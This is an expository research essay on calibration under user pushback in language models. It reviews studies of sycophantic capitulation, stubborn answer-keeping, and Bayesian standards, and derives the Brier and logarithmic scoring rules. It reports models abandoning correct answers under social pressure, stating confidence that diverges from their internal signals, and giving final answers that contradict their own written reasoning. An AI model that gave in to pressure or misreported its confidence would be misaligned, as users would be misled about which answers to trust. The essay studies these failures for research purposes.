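# Can proper scoring incentives train language models to hold calibrated positions under user pressure?

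## What does it mean to hold a calibrated position when a user disagrees?

Suppose a user asks a large language model for the capital of Australia and how sure it is. The model answers Canberra and puts the chance that this is right at 80%. The user replies that the answer is wrong but gives no reason. Canberra is the capital, so switching to Sydney would make the answer worse. But the model has nothing to check its answer against, and it had already put the chance of error at 20%. What should it answer now, and with what confidence?

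Two families of reward might train a model to handle user disagreement well. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rewards a forecaster most, on average, for reporting the probability it believes. Peer prediction rewards honest answers when nobody can check them. To judge whether either works, we need to define what handling disagreement well means, and researchers who study pushback do not all define it the same way.

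### Terms

A confidence report is the model's stated probability that its answer is correct, such as the 80% above. Other quantities are also called confidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four measures through the same conversations: the stated number, the probability the model assigns to the words of its own answer, a reading from its internal activations, and the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. The same user message often affected the four differently. From here on, "confidence" means the stated number, which is the one users see.

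Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy, so that answers given at 80% are right about 80% of the time. It belongs to a collection of answers, never to a single one. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compute it by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

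ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 of them (75%) right, and it gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points for the first group and zero for the second. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A model that gives every answer at 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust.

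A challenge is a user message that disputes the model's answer, with or without a reason or a rival answer. Tran separates the objection from what the paper calls the payload, the replacement answer that some objections carry, as "No, it's Sydney" does and "That's wrong" does not. Capitulation is giving up a correct answer after a challenge, and stubbornness is keeping a wrong answer after a valid challenge. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting showed stubbornness. It scored low initially and did not change its answers even when it received the correct information.

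Sycophancy here means moving towards the user's view by more than the evidence in the conversation warrants. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) defines its epistemic form similarly, as support for a claim that tracks the user's apparent stance beyond any new evidence the user has supplied. SycEval, a 2025 test in which a challenger rebuts factual answers, instead counts any change in correctness after the rebuttal as sycophancy, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It reports the two directions separately, but as *FIGS* (2026) points out, the same label can then cover both a warranted correction and a concession to pressure without evidence.

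Counting only the changes that turn out badly would not help either. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a revision should be judged by the support available at the time, because the model does not have the correct answer to check against, credible evidence can point to a wrong answer, and an unsupported assertion can be true. It follows that a model can capitulate without being sycophantic, as when it drops a correct answer in response to an excellent but misleading argument. It can also be sycophantic while moving from a wrong answer to the right one, if it does so merely because the user insisted.

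### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The simplest reward for question answering is the correctness reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. According to Damani and colleagues, nearly all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning has used binary rewards like this.

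Most experiments in this field pair the reward with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt (64 in the original experiments), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets a question right in eight of ten attempts. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each right answer receives (1 − 0.8) ÷ 0.4 = +0.5 and each wrong one (0 − 0.8) ÷ 0.4 = −2. The update then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes. If all ten responses earn the same reward, they provide no training signal.

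The correctness reward does not depend on the model's confidence. A right answer gets the same reward at 51% confidence as at 99%, even if it was a lucky guess. If training stops at the first answer, the reward also does not depend on how the model responds when the user objects. To reward good behaviour after an objection, one has to decide how confident the model should be at that point.

### Bayes' rule as the standard

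A rational agent would treat the user's opinion as a piece of evidence, as Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, put it, and Bayes' rule fixes how much a piece of evidence should count. The rule needs three numbers: the confidence before the challenge, how often this kind of user objects when the model is right, and how often when it is wrong. Let the prior confidence be 0.8, and let users object to 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Then

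P(right, given an objection) = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 ÷ 0.36 = 0.67

So the model should lower its confidence from 80% to 67%. If the user objects equally often whether the answer is right or wrong, perhaps out of habit or to see what happens, the objection carries no information and the model should stay at 80%. An objection from an expert who objects to only 10% of right answers but 70% of wrong ones should lower the model's confidence to 36%.

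| User | Objects when the model is right | Objects when it is wrong | Confidence after an objection | Confidence after no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 30% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.875 |
| Indiscriminate objector | 40% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expert | 10% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The arithmetic is easier in odds. A confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is right. The ordinary user's objection is twice as likely when the answer is wrong, so it halves the odds to 2 to 1. The expert's objection is seven times as likely when the answer is wrong, so it reduces the odds to 4 to 7. The size of the update depends only on this ratio, so a shy user who objects to 3% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones should move the model exactly as far as the ordinary user does. Capital letters or a third repetition should move it no further unless they too are more common when the model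 is wrong. Halving the odds lowers a confidence of 95% only to 90%, but lowers 50% to 33%. Botas and colleagues therefore measure shifts in log-odds, a scale on which a given piece of evidence produces the same shift wherever the model started.

A model should sometimes keep its answer while lowering its confidence in it. At 36%, Canberra is more likely wrong than right, but it can still be the best single guess. Suppose the question had four options and the remaining 64% were spread evenly over the other three, at about 21% each. The model should then still answer Canberra, but tell the expert it is much less confident. If the expert had named an alternative, much of the remaining probability would have gone to that alternative, and the model might well have had to change its answer. A test that records only whether the answer changed will miss the drop in confidence when the model keeps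 its answer.

### The martingale condition

On this account silence is evidence too. The ordinary user objects 36% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) and stays quiet the other 64%, and the model's confidence should be 0.67 in the first case and 0.875 in the second. The average is

0.36 × 0.67 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 0.80

which is where the model began. This is no accident of the numbers. Statisticians call it the martingale property: a Bayesian's expected future belief equals the present one. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, write it as E[Δb | prior = p] = 0, where Δb is the change in belief, and gloss it as the requirement that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update in advance. A model that could foresee ending up lower, on average, after hearing from the user would have reason to be lower already.

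If a model drops from 0.8 to 0.6 whenever the ordinary user objects and stays at 0.8 when the user says nothing, its average confidence afterwards is 0.36 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.73. It therefore loses an average of seven points of confidence per conversation. He and colleagues set out to measure the opposite failure, which they call belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favour of whatever the model already leaned towards.

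Economists have drawn a second test from the same property. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains that a Bayesian's expected belief movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty, regardless of how the evidence arises. Movement is the squared change in belief, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). The ordinary user produces an expected movement of 0.01 and lowers expected uncertainty from 0.16 to 0.15, so the two match. The model that drops to 0.6 moves by 0.014 on average, but its expected uncertainty goes up.

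However, a model that never changes its confidence passes both tests, since zero movement matches zero reduction in uncertainty. The martingale condition is necessary and detects predictable drift, but it does not distinguish a model that responds appropriately to the expert from one that ignores the expert.

### How far the standard reaches

In a real conversation, the model isn't given the two objection rates. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this, and use Bayes' rule to judge whether an update is warranted rather than to describe what models do. Atwell and colleagues instead elicit the model's own estimates of the likelihoods and check whether its final confidence follows from them. This tests coherence, which a model can have even when its estimates are absurd. For example, a model whose estimates implied that users are never wrong would be coherent if it gave in to every objection.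 For its confidence to be calibrated, the estimated rates must also be roughly true of the people who are actually objecting. This is a problem for experiments that challenge every answer, right or wrong. Their simulated user is the indiscriminate objector in the table, so a model that responds appropriately to ordinary users will appear to give in too easily.

Bayes' rule describes an agent that has already drawn every conclusion its information supports, but a language model that answered quickly has not. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which contains no argument and no rival answer. One of them, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12% of its wrong answers when its reply was limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), and 43% when the limit was 1,024. The longer reply let the model do work that it could have done before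 answering. If that work reveals a mistake, the model isn't conceding to the user by changing its answer. The objection itself is therefore no reason to move from 80%, but the model may still move if it rechecks its answer and finds a reason to.

### Pressure independence and evidence responsiveness

A model holding a calibrated position should change its answer in response to evidence but not social pressure. Always holding its ground would be a mistake with an expert, as would always giving way to a user who objects whether or not the answer is right. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two separate requirements and builds a training reward from them. Pressure independence means that adding social pressure doesn't change the distribution of the model's answers when the question and the evidence stay the same. Evidence responsiveness means that,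 at any level of pressure, the distribution differs when the evidence supports the opposite position. In the paper's example, a user disputes a medical answer. An explanation of how the body absorbs and clears the drug counts as evidence, while "As a doctor, you should agree with me" counts as pressure.

Both requirements are needed because a model can meet one by failing the other. A model that always repeats its first answer is unaffected by pressure, but it also never accepts a valid correction. Current models show signs of this trade-off. When Shapira and colleagues attached suggested answers to factual questions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion was attributed to a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 appears much better at resisting pressure, but it was also reluctant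 to adopt suggestions that would have corrected its mistakes.

An experiment can also set the two requirements against each other in a single prompt. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition in which the model's original answer, the user's answer and the answer in a supplied passage all differ. The model's choice shows whether it kept its original answer, gave in to the user or followed the evidence. The passage is deliberately counterfactual, so a model that follows it gives a factually false answer that the test counts as correct. This fits the view that updates should depend on the support available at the time.

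Evidence responsiveness, as defined, is rather weak because it requires only that the answers differ between the two bodies of evidence, not that they differ by the right amount. Bayes' rule is needed to determine that amount. Pressure independence is consistent with Bayes' rule as long as pressure means a message that is equally likely whether the model is right or wrong. But Mohsin and colleagues also class "As an expert, I believe..." as pressure, and the expert in the table moved the model from 80% to 36% without giving any reason. The table's expert has a known record, whereas anyone can type "as an expert". How far the bare claim should move a model depends on who makes such claims and how often they turn out to be right. Shapira and colleagues decline to set a general weight for it because, in their view, the answer also depends on the stakes and on the role people want the system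 to play.

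## How do language models' answers and confidence change when they are challenged?

In 2023 Laban and colleagues ran the FlipFlop experiment, in which a model answers a question, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model answers again. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models reversed about 46% of their answers and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Those models are obsolete, but many later studies also challenge an answer and count how often it changes.

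Such a count does not show whether the challenge did harm, because some reversals are corrections. Lee writes the net change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

where a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it gives up. The challenge helps whenever a is below c ÷ (c + k). Qwen3-4B, which corrected 43% of its wrong answers when it had room for a long reply, also gave up 13.6% of its right ones. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Its break-even accuracy was therefore 76%. It started at 66%, and an objection with no content left it 5.7 points more accurate. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would have lost about eight points. With short replies, Qwen3-4B gained no accuracy, so a test that allows nothing longer can make pushback look more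 harmful than it is.

High confidence only partly protected an answer. Lee recorded the probability that the model assigned to its first choice, and Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90%. Conceding to the user also didn't reliably mean that a model had changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it gave up only 20% of its right answers.

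### Measuring confidence without a remembered answer

Users complain both that language models cling to their first answers and that they give in too easily. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether both can be true of the same model. A language model has access only to the text in its prompt, so an experimenter can hide its first answer from it by leaving that answer out. This method would be impossible with people, because an experimenter can't delete their memory of a judgement they have made.

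The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options. It had two steps:

1. The model chose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. They rescaled these probabilities to match the model's actual accuracy. Confidence in this study is therefore a probability read from the model's output, and not a number that the model states.
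2. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also reported the advice of another language model, whose accuracy it gave as somewhere between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank.

The researchers made up the adviser, so they could choose its verdict and its accuracy. They combined two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy into 36 conditions, and the model answered 2,000 questions in each.

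The model changed its answer much less often when it could see that answer (13.1% of cases) than when the answer was hidden (32.5%). The effect is clearest where the advice was blank and so gave the model no new information. In those cases, its final confidence matched the Bayesian prediction almost exactly when its answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, the model never changed it, and its confidence ended up 0.21 too high on average. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, in which choosing an option increases confidence in it.

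The model did more than copy the answer it was shown. In a task where it had to pick the even number out of two, it changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time when its right answer had been replaced with the wrong one, against 8.8% when the right answer was left in place. The bias seems to depend more on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. When the second prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model, the bias disappeared, and the model changed its mind about equally often whether the answer was visible or hidden.

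### Opposing advice and the Bayesian prediction

Because the prompt states the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives an exact prediction for each case. Suppose the model puts 80% on option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks a. Then

P(b is right, given the advice) = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 0.63

The model's confidence should drop 17 points, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its change in confidence after opposing advice averaged 2.58 times the Bayesian change. A drop that large would take the model in this example to 37%, and it would switch answers. After supporting advice, Gemma's change in confidence was only 1.095 times the Bayesian change. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this asymmetry suggests sycophancy is not the whole explanation, since a sycophantic model should overweight agreement too.

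The point at which the model switched shows the same error. In a two-option question, a Bayesian gives up an answer only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. Gemma gave up answers of which it was far more confident than that:

| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | A Bayesian switches if its confidence is below | Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
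|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question does no better than chance, so its advice should not influence the model. The advice influenced the model as much as advice from an adviser with 77% accuracy should have.

In an ordinary conversation the model can see its first answer, so its attachment to that answer and its tendency to give objections too much weight partly offset each other. After opposing advice, the model changed its answer 85.0% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. Its final confidence in the first answer was on average 0.30 too low in the hidden condition and 0.086 too high in the visible one. The error is smaller in the visible condition partly because the two biases offset each other. Even there, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing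 its own answer, the model gave opposing advice about twice its proper weight. Training that removed only this excess weight could therefore leave the model stubborn, while removing only the attachment to its first answer could make it give in more than before.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their earlier answers when they could see them, and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice. But the advice was presented as coming from a language model with a stated track record, so the experiment measures how models weigh testimony and does not test the added effect of a user's displeasure.

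### The objection and the rival answer

Most real challenges don't include an accuracy figure. Tran tested the objection and the replacement answer separately by varying only the user's second message. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. The table shows the results after the second message.

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
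|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| Says the answer is correct | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Objects, gives no answer | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| States the right answer, no objection | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer, no objection | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

Tran concludes that models change their answers because of the answer a user states, not because the user objects. This clearly holds for corrections, since stating the right answer repaired most errors whether or not the user also objected. It holds less well when the model starts out right. A bare "I think that's wrong" made the model abandon 60% of its right answers, almost as many as stating a wrong answer did. Tran likens this effect to added randomness, since the objection unsettles the model's answer without suggesting another.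 Surprisingly, the model abandoned fewer right answers when the user objected and named a wrong answer than when the user only named the wrong answer.

The short-answer format probably contributed to the low rate of correction after a bare objection. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 15% of its errors, about the same share as Lee's model did with short replies. Tran does not claim that room to reason would not help.

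Supplying the right answer also worked best for the other models in Tran's main comparison, correcting at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. The models differed more in their resistance to wrong answers. On the same trivia questions, Microsoft's Phi-4 adopted the right answer in 50 cases and gave up only 8 right answers when offered a wrong one, while Llama-3-8B adopted 48 and gave up 56. Phi-4 appears able to recognise a correct answer once somebody names it, which is a modest form of responsiveness to evidence.

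Errors that survived one repetition of the question were very hard to correct without new content. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 persistent errors, repeating the question through the fifth turn fixed two, and starting a new chat fixed none. Giving the model an option to abstain produced no right answers. It abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly. When the user stated the right answer, the model corrected 75–95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing. Tran also tested four models with a sentence retrieved from a document in place of the user's assertion. Sentences that contained the answer fixed 67–76% of the errors. Irrelevant sentences, which lacked the answer, fixed at most 12% and reduced accuracy to between 30% and 78% on questions the models had answered correctly.

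A user can also sway a model by suggesting an answer before it responds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put "I believe the right answer is..." before MMLU questions and always named a wrong option. Seven models of about seven billion parameters chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The average includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway. A model guessing among four options would choose the user's 25% of the time, and the seven included old models such as Pythia and OPT. The models had also given no earlier answer, so the choice-supportive bias could not reduce their agreement with the user.

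Models in that study agreed with users who claimed to be experts about as often as with those who claimed to be beginners, with a difference of no more than 4.4% in any model. Gemma, by contrast, followed its adviser more often as the adviser's stated accuracy rose, so models can use numerical information about reliability. Newer models may also respond to descriptions of a source, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when Shapira and colleagues called the source of a suggestion trustworthy.

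Evidence from inside the models suggests that they process a bare objection differently from one that names a rival answer. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a run without the user's opinion, and measured how far this restored the right answer. When the user named a wrong answer in a second turn, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named it alongside the question. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four were the same. Several of the heads specific to bare doubt encoded the model's original right answer, apparently suppressing it. The study used models of seven to nine billion parameters and only questions on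 which the model gave in, but the result suggests that training against one kind of challenge may not carry over to the other.

### Drift without a challenge

Confidence can also drift when nobody objects. He and colleagues looked for predictable movement in the reasoning that a model writes before it settles on an answer. A second model read this reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line predicting each change in belief from the belief before it:

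Δb = β₁ × prior + β₀ + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A Bayesian scores zero because of the martingale property. With a score of 0.1, a model that starts at 80% gains six percentage points more per step than one that starts at 20%.

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Instructions to think critically barely changed it. Models with higher scores made worse forecasts in this study. They should have made better ones if the scores were positive only because the models' first beliefs were underconfident and reasoning correctly strengthened them.

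These scores come from 2024 and 2025 models reasoning without a user, so they do not measure how the models react to one. Together with Gemma's behaviour, they suggest that a model can drift towards its own view while it reasons and still move too far from that view when something contradicts it.

It is unclear whether ordinary follow-up questions cause a similar drift in newer models. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to elaborate on their answers over five turns, without agreeing or disagreeing with them. Harshavardhan predicted that confidence would rise, but it fell by three points in Claude, mostly on open-ended questions, and hardly changed in the other two. The study used 15 questions per model, too few for a firm conclusion.

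### Frontier models in 2026

Frontier models differ widely in how they respond to pushback. *Certainty robustness* (2026) put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions to several models and followed each answer with "Are you sure?". GPT-5.2's correct answers fell from 133 to 67 after the challenge. Gemini 3 Pro was the most robust, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as accurate after the challenge as before. Newer models have since replaced all three, but GPT-5.2's result shows that the FlipFlop problem still affected some models after 2023.

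The most recent test puts more pressure on the model because the user is emphatic. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars found in bridges and roofs. Each problem came with a correct worked solution from a supposed student, who insisted that it was wrong. The student claimed that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all disagreed with it, and asked the model not to say that the work looked right. The rate at which models rejected the solution to a problem they had solved correctly themselves ranged from 1.6% to 50.0%, and the leading models almost always accepted the correct work.

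Every model found more than 90% of planted errors when the student asked only whether the work was correct, so that steadiness was not mere approval of whatever the student wrote. Disagreement from a professor or an answer key would normally be strong evidence, but here the model could check every step itself, so the claimed disagreement should have had little weight. The study did not include neutral questions about correct work, so some of the rejections may reflect a general habit of finding fault. It also did not test whether the steady models would hold out against a student who insists that flawed work is right.

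A model's resistance to pressure can depend heavily on the user's wording. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat, and measured how often they endorsed the user's choice. Compared with a neutral question, "Luna is the better choice, right?" made older models slightly more likely to agree and many newer ones less likely. Claude Fable 5's agreement fell by 32 points. When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28 points below its neutral rate to 48 points above it. Both messages reveal the user's preference, so a model that discounted such preferences would respond to both in the same way.

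These questions have no right answer, so agreeing about a cat's name is not an error. The size of the drop also depends on the neutral question used for comparison, as Parikh shows by trying three versions. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a low sycophancy score as a general trait. Companies' own summaries are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 rates sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but also notes slightly more responses that are needlessly discouraging or dismissive. A lower rate of agreement can come from better judgement or from a more negative manner, and distinguishing the two requires tests that include users who are right.

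### Four confidence signals that do not move together

The frontier tests count answers and verdicts, so they don't show what happens to the model's confidence. Tran measured confidence in four ways, using the number the model states, the probability of the answer's own words (sequence likelihood), the probability of "true" (P(True)), and a reading from the model's internal activations. That reading comes from a probe, a simple classifier that Tran trained to separate right first answers from wrong ones and then left unchanged for the second turn.

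The table gives the average change in each measure for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer is correct | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

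Stated confidence fell every time, even when the user agreed with the model and when the user's correction raised its accuracy to 84.5%. It seems to have tracked the length of the conversation more than the evidence. Sequence likelihood often rose as the model repeated itself. The probe's output rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it corrected an error, so it tracked the model's commitment to an answer better than whether the answer was correct.

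P(True) changed mainly when the user contradicted the model with a wrong answer. When the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. Since P(True) cannot exceed 1, the model's new answers had, by this measure, at most a 15% chance of being true on average. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in models that write out their reasoning, mainly the Qwen3 family. Under repeated pressure, the written reasoning sometimes still reached the right conclusion while the final answer switched to a wrong one.

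The measures also differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. A common test is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before the user responded, stated confidence was at 0.56 and the other three measures were at about 0.85. After the user objected and proposed a wrong alternative, stated confidence rose to 0.73 and sequence likelihood fell to 0.63. Calibration error fell for stated confidence and rose for sequence likelihood.

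The disagreement among the measures is a more general finding than the exact pattern, which is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. In Phi-4, stated confidence rose after all four messages, and the rise in the probe's output on persistent errors held up on new questions in only two of the six models tested.

Rewarding one confidence signal in training may therefore not change the others. Training with a scoring rule on stated confidence might make the number the model writes accurate, while the model still drops right answers whenever a user names a wrong one. It would then give in as often as before and report low confidence afterwards. The training might also leave P(True) or the internal activations unchanged, so a developer who monitors those would see no improvement. Tran did not train any models, and training on one signal could in principle change the others to match. To find out, each experiment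 has to record the answer and more than one confidence signal both before and after the challenge.

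## Why does a proper scoring rule reward honest confidence?

The numerical confidence a model states is the easiest confidence signal to reward among those Tran compared, because it appears directly in the model's answer. It also predicted accuracy poorly. To correct it, a reward must be highest, on average, when the stated confidence equals the model's chance of being right.

Meteorologists had the same problem with human forecasters. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring systems used at the time tempted forecasters into "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they expected. He proposed a score for probability forecasts that would give forecasters no reason to hedge.

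### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. For a confidence report, the outcome y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Call the reported probability q and the believed probability p. If S(q, y) is a penalty, so that lower is better, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0)

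The rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a lower expected penalty than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The condition has to hold for every p because the person applying the rule does not know what the forecaster believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definition for rewards, with the inequality reversed.

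The correctness reward ignores stated confidence, so it is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives no reason to report confidence honestly. Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar case, the zero-one score, which rewards a forecast if the outcome it rated most likely occurs. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects the same score from reporting 51%, 70% or 99%.

Both definitions treat the answer as fixed and apply only to the confidence stated for it. This matters when the rule is used as a training reward, because a model in training can also change its answer.

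### The Brier rule

The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier rule is strictly proper. The second term is the penalty an honest forecaster should expect, and it depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. It is 0.25 at a belief of 50%, 0.16 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%.

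Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the error raised to some other power n greater than 1, the best report would satisfy

(q ÷ (1 − q))ⁿ⁻¹ = p ÷ (1 − p)

and this gives q = p for every belief only when n = 2. With cubed errors, a forecaster who believes 70% should say 60%. With a power of 1.5, the same forecaster should say 84%.

### The logarithmic rule

The logarithmic penalty is −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Gneiting and Raftery trace it back to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The expected penalty is

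−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its derivative with respect to q is

−p ÷ q + (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q) = (q − p) ÷ (q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the derivative has the same sign as q − p. The expected penalty therefore falls as q increases towards p and rises as q increases beyond it. Its only minimum is at q = p, so the logarithmic rule is strictly proper too.

The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, unlike the Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1. A forecaster who states 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic rule to train a language model, and therefore kept the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 when computing the reward.

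### Why a linear rule fails

The simplest penalty would be the plain distance between the report and the outcome: 1 − q if the answer is right and q if it is wrong. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

The expected penalty is a straight line in q, so unless p is one half, its lowest point is at one end. A forecaster does best to report 100% if their belief is above 50% and 0% if it is below. The rule therefore encourages the same report from people who are 51% and 99% sure. Gneiting and Raftery note that the linear score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

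Under the linear rule, each extra point of confidence lowers the penalty if the answer is right and raises it by the same amount if the answer is wrong, whatever the current report. If the answer is more likely right than wrong, raising the report therefore always lowers the expected penalty. Under the Brier rule, a small increase in the report lowers the penalty in proportion to 1 − q if the answer is right and raises it in proportion to q if the answer is wrong. As the report rises, the possible reduction shrinks and the possible increase grows. Weighted by their probabilities, the two are equal exactly at q = p.

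The table gives the penalties for a forecaster who believes 70%.

| Rule | Report | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** |
| Brier | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Logarithmic | 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | **0.61** |
| Logarithmic | 1.0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
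| Linear | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Linear | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | **0.30** |

A report of 100% scores best under all three rules whenever the answer is right, which happens 70% of the time. On average, though, the honest report of 70% scores better under the Brier and logarithmic rules, because the large penalty for an occasional confident error outweighs the small gains on the other questions. Over 100 such questions, the honest forecaster should collect a total Brier penalty of about 21, and one who always claims certainty should collect about 30.

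### The convex function behind every proper rule

The Brier and logarithmic rules are two of infinitely many proper scoring rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterized proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Savage's 1971 paper used them as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version of Savage's result. Apart from technical conditions on infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function, and strictly proper exactly when that function is strictly convex.

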